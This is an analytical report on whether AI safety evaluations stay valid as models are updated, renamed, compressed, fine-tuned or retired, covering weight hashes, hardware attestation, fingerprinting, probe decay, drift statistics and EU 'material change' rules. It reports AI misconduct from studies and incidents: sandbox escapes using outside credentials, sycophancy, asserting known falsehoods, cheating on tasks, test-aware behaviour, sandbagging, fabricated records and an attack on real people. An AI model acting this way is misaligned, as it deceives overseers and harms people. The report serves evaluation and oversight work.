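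DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten successive models behind the name "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and December 2025, including two introduced a week apart in September 2025. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to an eleventh, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. An evaluation of "deepseek-chat" could therefore describe any of 11 models. DeepSeek published a date and version for each update, so a reader who knows when an evaluator ran a test can look up the model, which GPT-5's system card does not allow.

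A model name that includes a version number can still refer to different models over time. The name deepseek-v4-flash, which let customers call V4-Flash directly, referred to three different models in less than five months. On 31 July, DeepSeek put a version with new post-training (the later stages of training) behind the name. On 10 September, it retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash.

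### When the tested version is retired

Even when an evaluation identifies its version precisely, its results are hard to check once nobody can run that version. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply quotes 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07, with gpt-5.5 as the recommended replacement. After that date, OpenAI's API customers won't be able to test whether the snapshot reproduces the scores on GPT-5's system card. Another thread on the forum gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, after which part of the fingerprint study will also be impossible to repeat.

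Providers' status labels do not show whether, or how thoroughly, a model has been evaluated. OpenAI, for example, calls a model active, deprecated or shut down depending on whether it still accepts requests and whether the company has announced its retirement.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports on 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, and 17 of the models lasted less than two years. The sample is small and does not include every retirement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Neither rule requires anyone to keep the model itself available, so a regulator could have a complete file on a model it cannot test.

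Testing a replacement model does not substitute for testing the model it replaced. When the hosting company Groq retired Llama 3.3 70B, one of its recommended replacements was GPT-OSS 120B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models' answers in 50 cases that called for a decision to approve or decline, and the decisions differed in 19 (38%). Part of the difference may come from the settings, because GPT-OSS 120B had a higher limit on answer length and a specified reasoning level. Chance explains little of the difference, since repeating a request to the same model changed the decision in only about 2% of cases.

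Another company sometimes still hosts an old version after its developer withdraws it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September. A tester could have used the Bedrock copy during those 143 days. But a host may add its own filters, as Microsoft's Azure does by default with OpenAI's models, so retesting a hosted copy would give better evidence about the model's capabilities than about its refusals.

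Evaluators can prepare for a model's retirement by keeping every raw answer and recording the exact version, settings and instructions, as Ku and Siddiqui recommend. A later reviewer could rescore the old answers or look for mistakes. Answering a new question about the model would require access to the model itself, for instance through escrow, where a third party holds a copy.

### Content hashes and alias maps

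A developer could publish a hash of the tested weights in its system card without revealing the weights. Anyone who later has access to a copy, such as an inspector or a user of an openly released model, could hash it to check that it is identical to the tested version. This takes very little effort. Among the companies in the scorecard, only the host Replicate offers something similar for served models. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and request the same deployment later.

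An API customer sees only the hash that the host reports and has to trust that the host ran the matching file. A hash also covers only the data used to compute it. The hash of Larch's weights would have stayed the same in March, when the developer rewrote the chat product's instructions. If the developer hashed the entire configuration, even correcting a typo in the instructions would produce a new hash, and readers would need some other way to tell whether the change mattered.

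An alias map is a table showing which snapshot each alias points to. If it includes dates and keeps its old entries, a reader can use it to trace an old evaluation of "larch" to larch-0110. Maintaining it takes little more work than keeping a web page up to date. The map is only the provider's statement and isn't proof by itself, but others can check a dated public statement, which makes a false one riskier for the provider.

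Maps fail when they are incomplete, and few would list changes to instructions or filters. A map for the API may also not cover the chatbot. Customers need to know about future changes too. For example, the customer who started the *Clarification needed* thread asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated snapshot shut down and, if so, which model it would point to.

### Attestation by secure hardware

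Attestation replaces some of the trust in the provider with trust in a chip. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot normally read or alter. It works in three steps:

1. The provider loads its software into the protected area, and the hardware computes a hash of what it has loaded, called a measurement.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
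3. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the published value for the tested system.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to apply this to safety tests. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to the protected area, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. The protected area runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When a user later sends a request, the protected area checks that the loaded model has the same hash, then returns the answer with a signed statement linking it to the score. None of the nine developers offered this match between the model in service and the model evaluated.

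Their prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, mainly because it had to run on general-purpose processors. Newer graphics processors have their own protected modes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that these modes reduced the amount of text processed by about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not measure the overhead of attestation itself. Their lower figure is consistent with *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which found a loss of under 3% at high load on an older NVIDIA chip. Computing cost therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Providers would have to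 agree to take part, publish measurements that outsiders can interpret and build systems for managing the keys.

The guarantee fails if someone extracts the signing key, because they can then sign false measurements. According to *πCreds* (2026), researchers have shown that people with physical access to the hardware can extract the key in practice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says that designers of these systems have tended to give up resistance to physical attack for speed, so users have to judge the security of the building separately. This is a problem when AI developers run their own data centres, because the company under scrutiny has physical access to the chips. Attestation also covers only what is inside the protected area, so the measurement does not include a filter that runs on another machine.

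Another approach uses cryptography instead of special hardware. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider proves that it computed a small sample of its answers correctly. The paper reports that this reduces processing speed by less than 1%. The method targets providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model or compressing the promised one. Sampling suits that purpose because such a provider would cheat on many requests, but it is less suited to detecting a change that affects only a few dangerous requests.

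### Fingerprinting from outside

Outsiders can also look for changes without the provider's help by asking a model the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. Rerunning a full set of benchmarks this way is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a much cheaper method. It uses very short prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely in the model's response, so even a slight change in the weights can shift the odds towards one of them. The monitor sends five such prompts 50 times each to establish a baseline, then sends each one three times per check. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year for each endpoint (one model served by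 one provider).

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in the public change log of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method needs suitable prompts, which the researchers found for only 78% of the 131 endpoints in a wider search that excluded expensive ones.

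*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests and compares the overall pattern of answers with an earlier one. In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. In December 2025 it also flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to different hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but there may have been no reason to doubt any safety result. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 registered a change, which makes it hard to pick out an important one.

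These methods detect that an endpoint has changed since the baseline, but showing that it runs a particular model is harder. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from the output of their compressed versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Safety tests cannot show which model is running either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-teaming does not reveal whether the served model is the expected one.

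Fingerprinting therefore depends on a baseline. If an evaluator takes a fingerprint on the day of the test and publishes it with the report, later readers can compare it with the service they use. The hospital that finds Larch's January report in August has no such fingerprint to compare. If a developer runs its tests internally before release, outsiders can start monitoring only once the product is on sale, when it may already differ from the tested version.

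A provider that wants to hide a change can also recognise the questions and keep its answers the same. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the questions so that others can repeat the check, while keeping a second set private and replacing it regularly. If answers change only on the private set, the provider may have adapted to the public one. Testers would also need to make their requests look like ordinary traffic, which may conflict with terms that restrict benchmarking.

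The methods perform differently on Larch's three changes. The table assumes that the developer or an outside monitor started using each method in January, and that the monitor sent its questions to the alias "larch" through the API.

| Method | March: new chat instructions | May: new weights | July: web access for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Missed | Revealed | Missed |
| Alias map | Missed | Revealed | Missed |
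| Attestation of the entire chat product | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Fingerprint taken through the API | Missed | Probably detected, cause unknown | Missed |

### When "undetermined" is the right label

For everyday purposes, it is more useful to accept a provider's specific public commitments, and to note that the match between the tested and served systems depends on them, than to apply the label "undetermined" strictly. If Larch's developer promises never to change the weights behind larch-0110, the hospital can treat the January score on viruses as current for that version "on the developer's word". On a strict reading, every published result from the nine developers is undetermined for outsiders, because outsiders cannot confirm that the served system is the tested one. The label would then not help a buyer choose between products.

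"Undetermined" is the right label where there is no such commitment to rely on, or where evidence contradicts it:

- The report names only a product or family, as GPT-5's system card does, and nobody has published the exact version.
- The result depends on undisclosed parts of the product, as most refusal rates for chat products do.
- Outside monitoring has detected a lasting change that the provider has not explained.
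- The provider retired a version before anyone established whether it was the tested one. In this case the label may be permanent.

If the provider discloses a material change and no evaluation covers the new version, the label becomes "unassessed". A regulator that suspects a provider of concealing a change needs a stricter standard than the hospital does, because the provider's word is in dispute. For that regulator, the status stays undetermined until it inspects the system or obtains an attestation from hardware the provider could not have tampered with.

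## Why test results stop holding

Suppose the hospital learns that its staff would use a different version of Larch from the one the developer tested in January. It then has to decide how much of the report to believe, which depends on what changed between the versions. Researchers have measured the effects of some changes much more thoroughly than others.

### Compression and further training

The most systematic experiment so far tested safety monitors rather than evaluations. These activation monitors, or probes, are small classifiers that use a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) to flag signs of trouble, such as a request for harmful help. Developers often train a probe on one version of a model and keep using it as the model changes. If the probe stops working, published results for safeguards that include it also go out of date.

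Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models with downloadable weights, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The four tasks were detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan then changed the models in 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes on the same questions. Five of the changes were forms of quantisation, which compresses the weights. The other seven were fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrow set of examples, with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model. Duan kept the add-on separate in three cases and merged it into the weights in three more. The seventh used QLoRA, which starts from a compressed model.

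Duan scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of what it is meant to detect above a random example of something else. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Before the main run, Duan decided to count a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a score below 0.70 as a failure.

| Change to the model | Probe tests | Big drops | Failures |
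|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five forms) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, add-on kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, add-on merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The difference between compression and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is too large to be explained by Duan's choice of cutoff. But the percentages are less precise than they look. All 2,520 tests come from the same two models, and the two LoRA rows are almost the same result counted twice, because merging the add-on made hardly any difference.

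A probe can also become much less useful in practice when its AUC falls only slightly. Across all the changes, the harmfulness probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.024. But when Duan set the probes to raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The fine-tuned models had mostly kept the information the probes used, but in a slightly different form. Probes that Duan retrained on the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a further trial, translating the new activations back into the old form, which requires no labelled examples, rescued all 111 damaged probes. Duan counted a probe as rescued if it regained half of its lost performance or rose above 0.70, so some rescued probes may still have performed worse than before.

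The damage varied by task. Big drops affected 57% of the tests for personal information but only 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that quantisation did little damage and fine-tuning a lot, but it gives reason to doubt that probes for refusals are safe to keep. On a related model, Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) after the model was trained on refusals. This loss was on XSTest, the same set of questions that Duan had used for the sturdiest probes.

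These experiments concern instruments that read a model's internals. Duan also cites two earlier papers on how fine-tuning affects behaviour. *Shadow Alignment* (2023), by Yang, Wang and colleagues, showed how easily someone can deliberately undo a model's safety training. A 2024 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when nobody intends it. Researchers have since tried to keep later training from damaging the parts of a network that govern refusals, but developers who use these methods still have to check that they worked.

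### What changes from one release to the next

A new release usually combines many changes, so outsiders can compare the results but seldom trace a difference to its cause. Anthropic's sandbox test shows how large the differences can be. The company gave its models more than 1,800 tasks inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of tasks in which each model used login details or files from outside:

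| Model | Used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by more than 90% over two updates to one product line. Anyone who used the Mythos 5 figure for Mythos 5.2 would have greatly overestimated the rate, though this would have been an error on the side of caution.

Other properties got worse in the same series. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most respects, including misuse and flattery, but was somewhat easier to mislead with harmful standing instructions and lectured or discouraged users slightly more. A reader told only that a release was "safer overall" would not know which results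 had worsened.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) cites a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou as evidence that a model's behaviour can drift between releases even as its general capability improves.

A model's capabilities can also change while its name stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. About a month later, AISI tested a checkpoint saved later in training, which Anthropic also called Mythos Preview. Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that this checkpoint succeeded in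 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days, but none of its checks covered sycophancy, the property that went wrong (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

Between May 2024 and the April update, OpenAI released five other major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. For each update, it trained the model on good example answers and then used reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that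 together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good.
- Experts who talked with the model at length did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, concentrated on harm by malicious users. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, for instance about suicide and health.
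- In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy test. Managers had to choose between good test results and the vague unease of a few experts, and they chose the test results. The A/B test was a particularly poor safeguard because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so the test repeated the bias of the new reward signal instead of checking it.

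The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. The model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week.

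OpenAI had fresh test results for the new version but had not assessed it for sycophancy. Rerunning all the old tests would have produced the same reassuring results, because re-testing helps only if it covers the property that changed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done in April because it expected users to notice little difference.

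Users exposed the flattery within three days because it showed up in ordinary conversation. They would be much less likely to notice that a model had become slightly more willing to help with rare and dangerous requests.

### The drift statistic

One way to look for less visible changes is to send the same requests to both versions and count how often they respond differently. Abbas and colleagues define a drift statistic for this:

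*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request drawn at random from those the system receives, and *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are the types of outcome that the old and new versions produce for it, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or carrying out an action. *D* is the share of requests for which the two versions produce different types of outcome. Evaluators estimate it on a regression set, a fixed collection of requests they use to compare each version with the last.

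Suppose Larch's developer sends 1,000 requests to both versions:

| | larch-0512 answers | larch-0512 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| larch-0110 answers | 870 | 30 |
| larch-0110 refuses | 30 | 70 |

Both versions refuse 100 requests, so a report that gave only the refusal rate would show no change. But the versions disagree on 60 requests, so *D* is 6%. The 30 requests that the old version refused and the new one answers are the ones to read first. They may include both harmless medical questions that Larch should have answered all along and requests it should still refuse.

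A low *D* does not rule out a serious change. If one request in 10,000 concerns dangerous viruses, and the new version answers every one that the old version refused, *D* rises by only 0.01 percentage points. Evaluators therefore need to calculate *D* separately for the most harmful kinds of request. *D* also does not measure changes in the content of answers. In April 2025, a balanced reply and a flattering one would both have counted as "answer", so *D* could have been zero even though the chatbot had become more flattering. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers too, and adding new requests to the fixed set.

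Some disagreement between versions is only noise, because a model may respond differently to the same request. Evaluators can judge how much is noise by repeating requests to a single version, as Ku and Siddiqui did when they compared a retired model with its replacement.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Detecting rare failures takes large samples. A version with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of passing 300 test prompts without a failure, which is about 4.9% when *p* = 1%. By the usual 95% standard, zero failures in 300 prompts therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In a service that received a million such requests, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures.

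Showing that an update has made things worse takes far more prompts. A standard formula gives the number needed for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the divisor is 0.0001, so *n* is about 2,300 prompts per version. An evaluator who ran only 300 prompts on each version would usually miss this increase.

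Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on and also on some others, about 800 shared prompts are enough to detect the same rise. More are needed as the two versions' failures overlap less.

By this standard, the January report on Larch provides weak evidence. With 500 office tasks per version, the developer would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting a rise in unauthorised steps from 2% to 4%. The refusal rate of 96 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 90% to 98%, so if larch-0512 refused 92 out of 100 similar requests, that alone would not show that it had got worse.

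Published comparisons vary just as much in the strength of their evidence. Anthropic's sandbox figures of 39% and 3.1% differ by far more than chance could explain across more than 1,800 tasks, but the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is no evidence of a real difference. AISI's 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts are also weak evidence, since two equally capable models with success rates near 50% would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. For a dangerous capability, though, whether the model can do the task at all may matter more than its average success rate, and the newer checkpoint showed that it can complete "Cooling Tower" by doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

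All these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble those the system will face in use. A person looking for a weakness does not choose prompts at random, and increasing the sample size does not correct for that.

### Results that age while the model stands still

A capability score depends on how hard the testers tried. In AISI's cyber tests, a model's result depends on its token budget. For one series of tasks, AISI uses a budget of 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easy to compare but, AISI says, understates what they can do. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", and The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was still improving when the model reached that limit. Anyone with a larger budget or better supporting software might therefore get better results from the same weights. These tests had no active defenders, so they don't show whether the model could break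 into a well-protected network.

Tests also become less useful when models get too good at them. In Shah's account of the May results, the newest models succeeded so often on the shorter tasks that AISI could not put a tight upper limit on their ability. A near-perfect score shows that a model is more capable than the test can measure, but not by how much. The result remains true, but it no longer helps anyone decide whether the next model is more dangerous.

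Test results for safeguards become outdated as attackers learn. The UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. Between two generations of models, the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold improvement. That is real progress, but it measures how long the first person takes to find the method. Once someone publishes it, others can copy it in minutes, and the model is then as easy to misuse as one whose safeguards failed immediately.

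Even when a model does not change, better testing methods can reveal more capability than the old score showed, and new attacks can reveal weaker safeguards. An old report is therefore more likely to understate the model's risk than to overstate it, and this becomes more likely each year.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct for because it can raise or lower a score. Evidence that a model guessed it was being tested changes what its score means, even if the score was published months earlier.

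The best comparison of tests with real use is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which examines whether AI agents respect warnings and restrictions they meet during long tasks. It compares six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, contrary to the common fear that models behave well only when watched. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

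The models mentioned being evaluated in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. But suspicion alone didn't seem to cause the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly. When they told it what the evaluation measured, the rate rose or fell substantially depending on whether the description was right. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. The lower rate makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one will ignore it to pass. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

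A model update may change how a model responds to being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on Anthropic's newest models, using a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other tempting tasks, but cheated on a less obvious one, a programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. The main result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, part of the reduction in cheating between the two versions comes from Fable 5.2 recognising when it is being tested.

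The same doubt applies to the 3.1% in the sandbox test, because Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. Help Net Security notes that both models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema examines these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell in which direction, or how far, to adjust the sandbox result.

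Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, even if the model believes the test is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model believes about its surroundings. When a model suspects it is being tested, a good result deserves less trust than a bad one, because the bad one at least shows what the model is willing to do.

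A model might also hide what it can do. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic considers "sandbagging". A sandbagging model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities, either on someone's instructions or by its own choice. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

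Detection may be getting harder. Monitors commonly rely on the reasoning text a model writes as it works, and testers use the same text to notice when a model suspects it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as a problem for investigating incidents as well as preventing them.

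More realistic tests help for a while. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that models can recognize even a replay of a genuine conversation as a test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. The company therefore supplements fixed tests by observing models in real use and by running auditing agents that search for failures. Those audits have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Observing models in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but only after people have started to depend on the model.

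### What the type of change predicts

Compression is the most predictable change, but Duan still recommends a spot check afterward. The evidence that its effects are mild comes from probes on two small models, and Duan cites earlier work in which compression altered models' trustworthiness and robustness.

An evaluator should expect some test results to stop holding after fine-tuning, but can't be sure which ones. Duan trained a program to rank probes by how much performance each was expected to lose, using only information available before the update. If an evaluator could recheck only 30% of the probes, following this ranking would raise the share of large drops found by up to 38 percentage points compared with cruder methods. But the program did little better than simple averages on a model that was not in its training data. It can help a developer decide what to check first, but it can't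 replace the checks. No comparable tool exists for refusals or capability scores.

The evidence on changes to instructions and filters comes mostly from incidents. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery in one night by editing the system prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic largely fixed shortcomings in the same way, including some in child safety. If a few lines of instructions can fix a safety problem that quickly, they can presumably cause one too. Filters can change just as abruptly. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Anthropic says the new safeguards are equally robust, but it still has to support that claim with evidence.

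Based on this evidence, Larch's developer should repeat the refusal test after the March update and all three tests after the May update. The May training also used ratings from users, which contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, so the developer should test for sycophancy, which the January report did not cover. For the web access added in July, the developer needs new tests rather than repeats. These should give Larch web pages to search and include planted instructions for it to resist.

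## Material change: when the law requires a new assessment

Most rules require a new assessment only after a material change. A careful developer would run new tests after each of Larch's three updates, but the law might not require them.

Existing rules set different thresholds for a material change. One EU criterion is the amount of computing power used to make the change, whatever the result. Under the EU's rules for high-risk products, the test is whether the change affects the product's purpose or its compliance with the law. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the test in the EU's Code of Practice is whether the developer's argument for releasing the model still holds.

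### The "materially undermined" test

Developers that have signed the Code may release a model only after deciding that its systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. The Model Report must justify that decision in detail and, under Measure 7.2, list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

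Suppose Larch were advanced enough for the Code to apply. In January its developer might have argued that the risk from viruses was acceptable because the model's score of 31% was well below the 50% threshold. It could have added that this argument would fail if Larch gained web access. The July update would then have required a new report, with no debate about whether web access was important. Naming conditions in advance is useful because a developer has less reason to play down an event before it happens than in the week of a product launch. But the Code sets no standard for how specific the conditions must be. A developer could name "a significant increase in capability", which would leave open whether a given update required a new report.

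Measure 7.6 obliges the developer to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The European Commission's text gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer named in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what it has access to, such as tools and computing power) have changed materially or are about to. Further training, new tools and more computing time per answer can all have this effect.
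- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into materially different products.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Later developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate. For instance, testing methods may have improved a great deal, or the old tests may turn out to be poor predictors of behaviour outside the laboratory.

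The last two grounds can apply to a model that hasn't changed. A "similar" model may belong to a competitor, so a company may have to revisit its report because of another company's accident. The fifth ground would plausibly cover a finding that a model had recognised its safety tests as tests, if the developer's argument relied on the model's good behaviour in them.

Three of the five examples in the list use the word "materially", so the list illustrates the test without supplying a measure. Abraham and Bucknall criticise AI governance frameworks in general for depending on terms such as "material change" and seldom tying them to any threshold in a model's behaviour. The developer is also the first to judge whether it has reasonable grounds, and the AI Office can only disagree afterwards.

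Still, testing the argument has an advantage over measuring only the size of the update, which would treat a five-point rise the same wherever it started. The Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide that a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak testing, safeguards that fail and improvements in the model after the assessment. If an update raised Larch's score on viruses from 31% to 36%, the January argument would probably still hold. The same rise in a model that had started at 46% would put it over the threshold.

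### Before or after release

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish both the new report and the risk assessment behind it before putting the change on the market. The assessment has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. The developer may reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For the July update, Larch's developer could concentrate on tests with web access. It could keep the January score as evidence of what the model could answer from memory, provided it showed that the May training had not affected that result.

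For the other grounds, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of the problem. This matters for urgent repairs because, as the cryptography programme found, a strict rule that every changed product must pass its tests first can keep a vulnerable version in service. Suppose someone publishes an attack on Larch and the developer tightens a filter the same afternoon. Since the attack, not the repair, undermined the old justification, the developer could reasonably release the repair at once and update the report later. This is an interpretation, because the Code has no explicit provision for emergency fixes.

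The Code suggests 20 business days for testing, so a developer would normally hold back a material update for about four weeks. After approving the updated report, the developer has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer must supply an interim version that explains why it thinks the update is safe, what would invalidate that reasoning, how it decided to proceed, and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The extension gives the developer no extra time to finish its tests, but it may leave the Office without the detailed results for up to three weeks.

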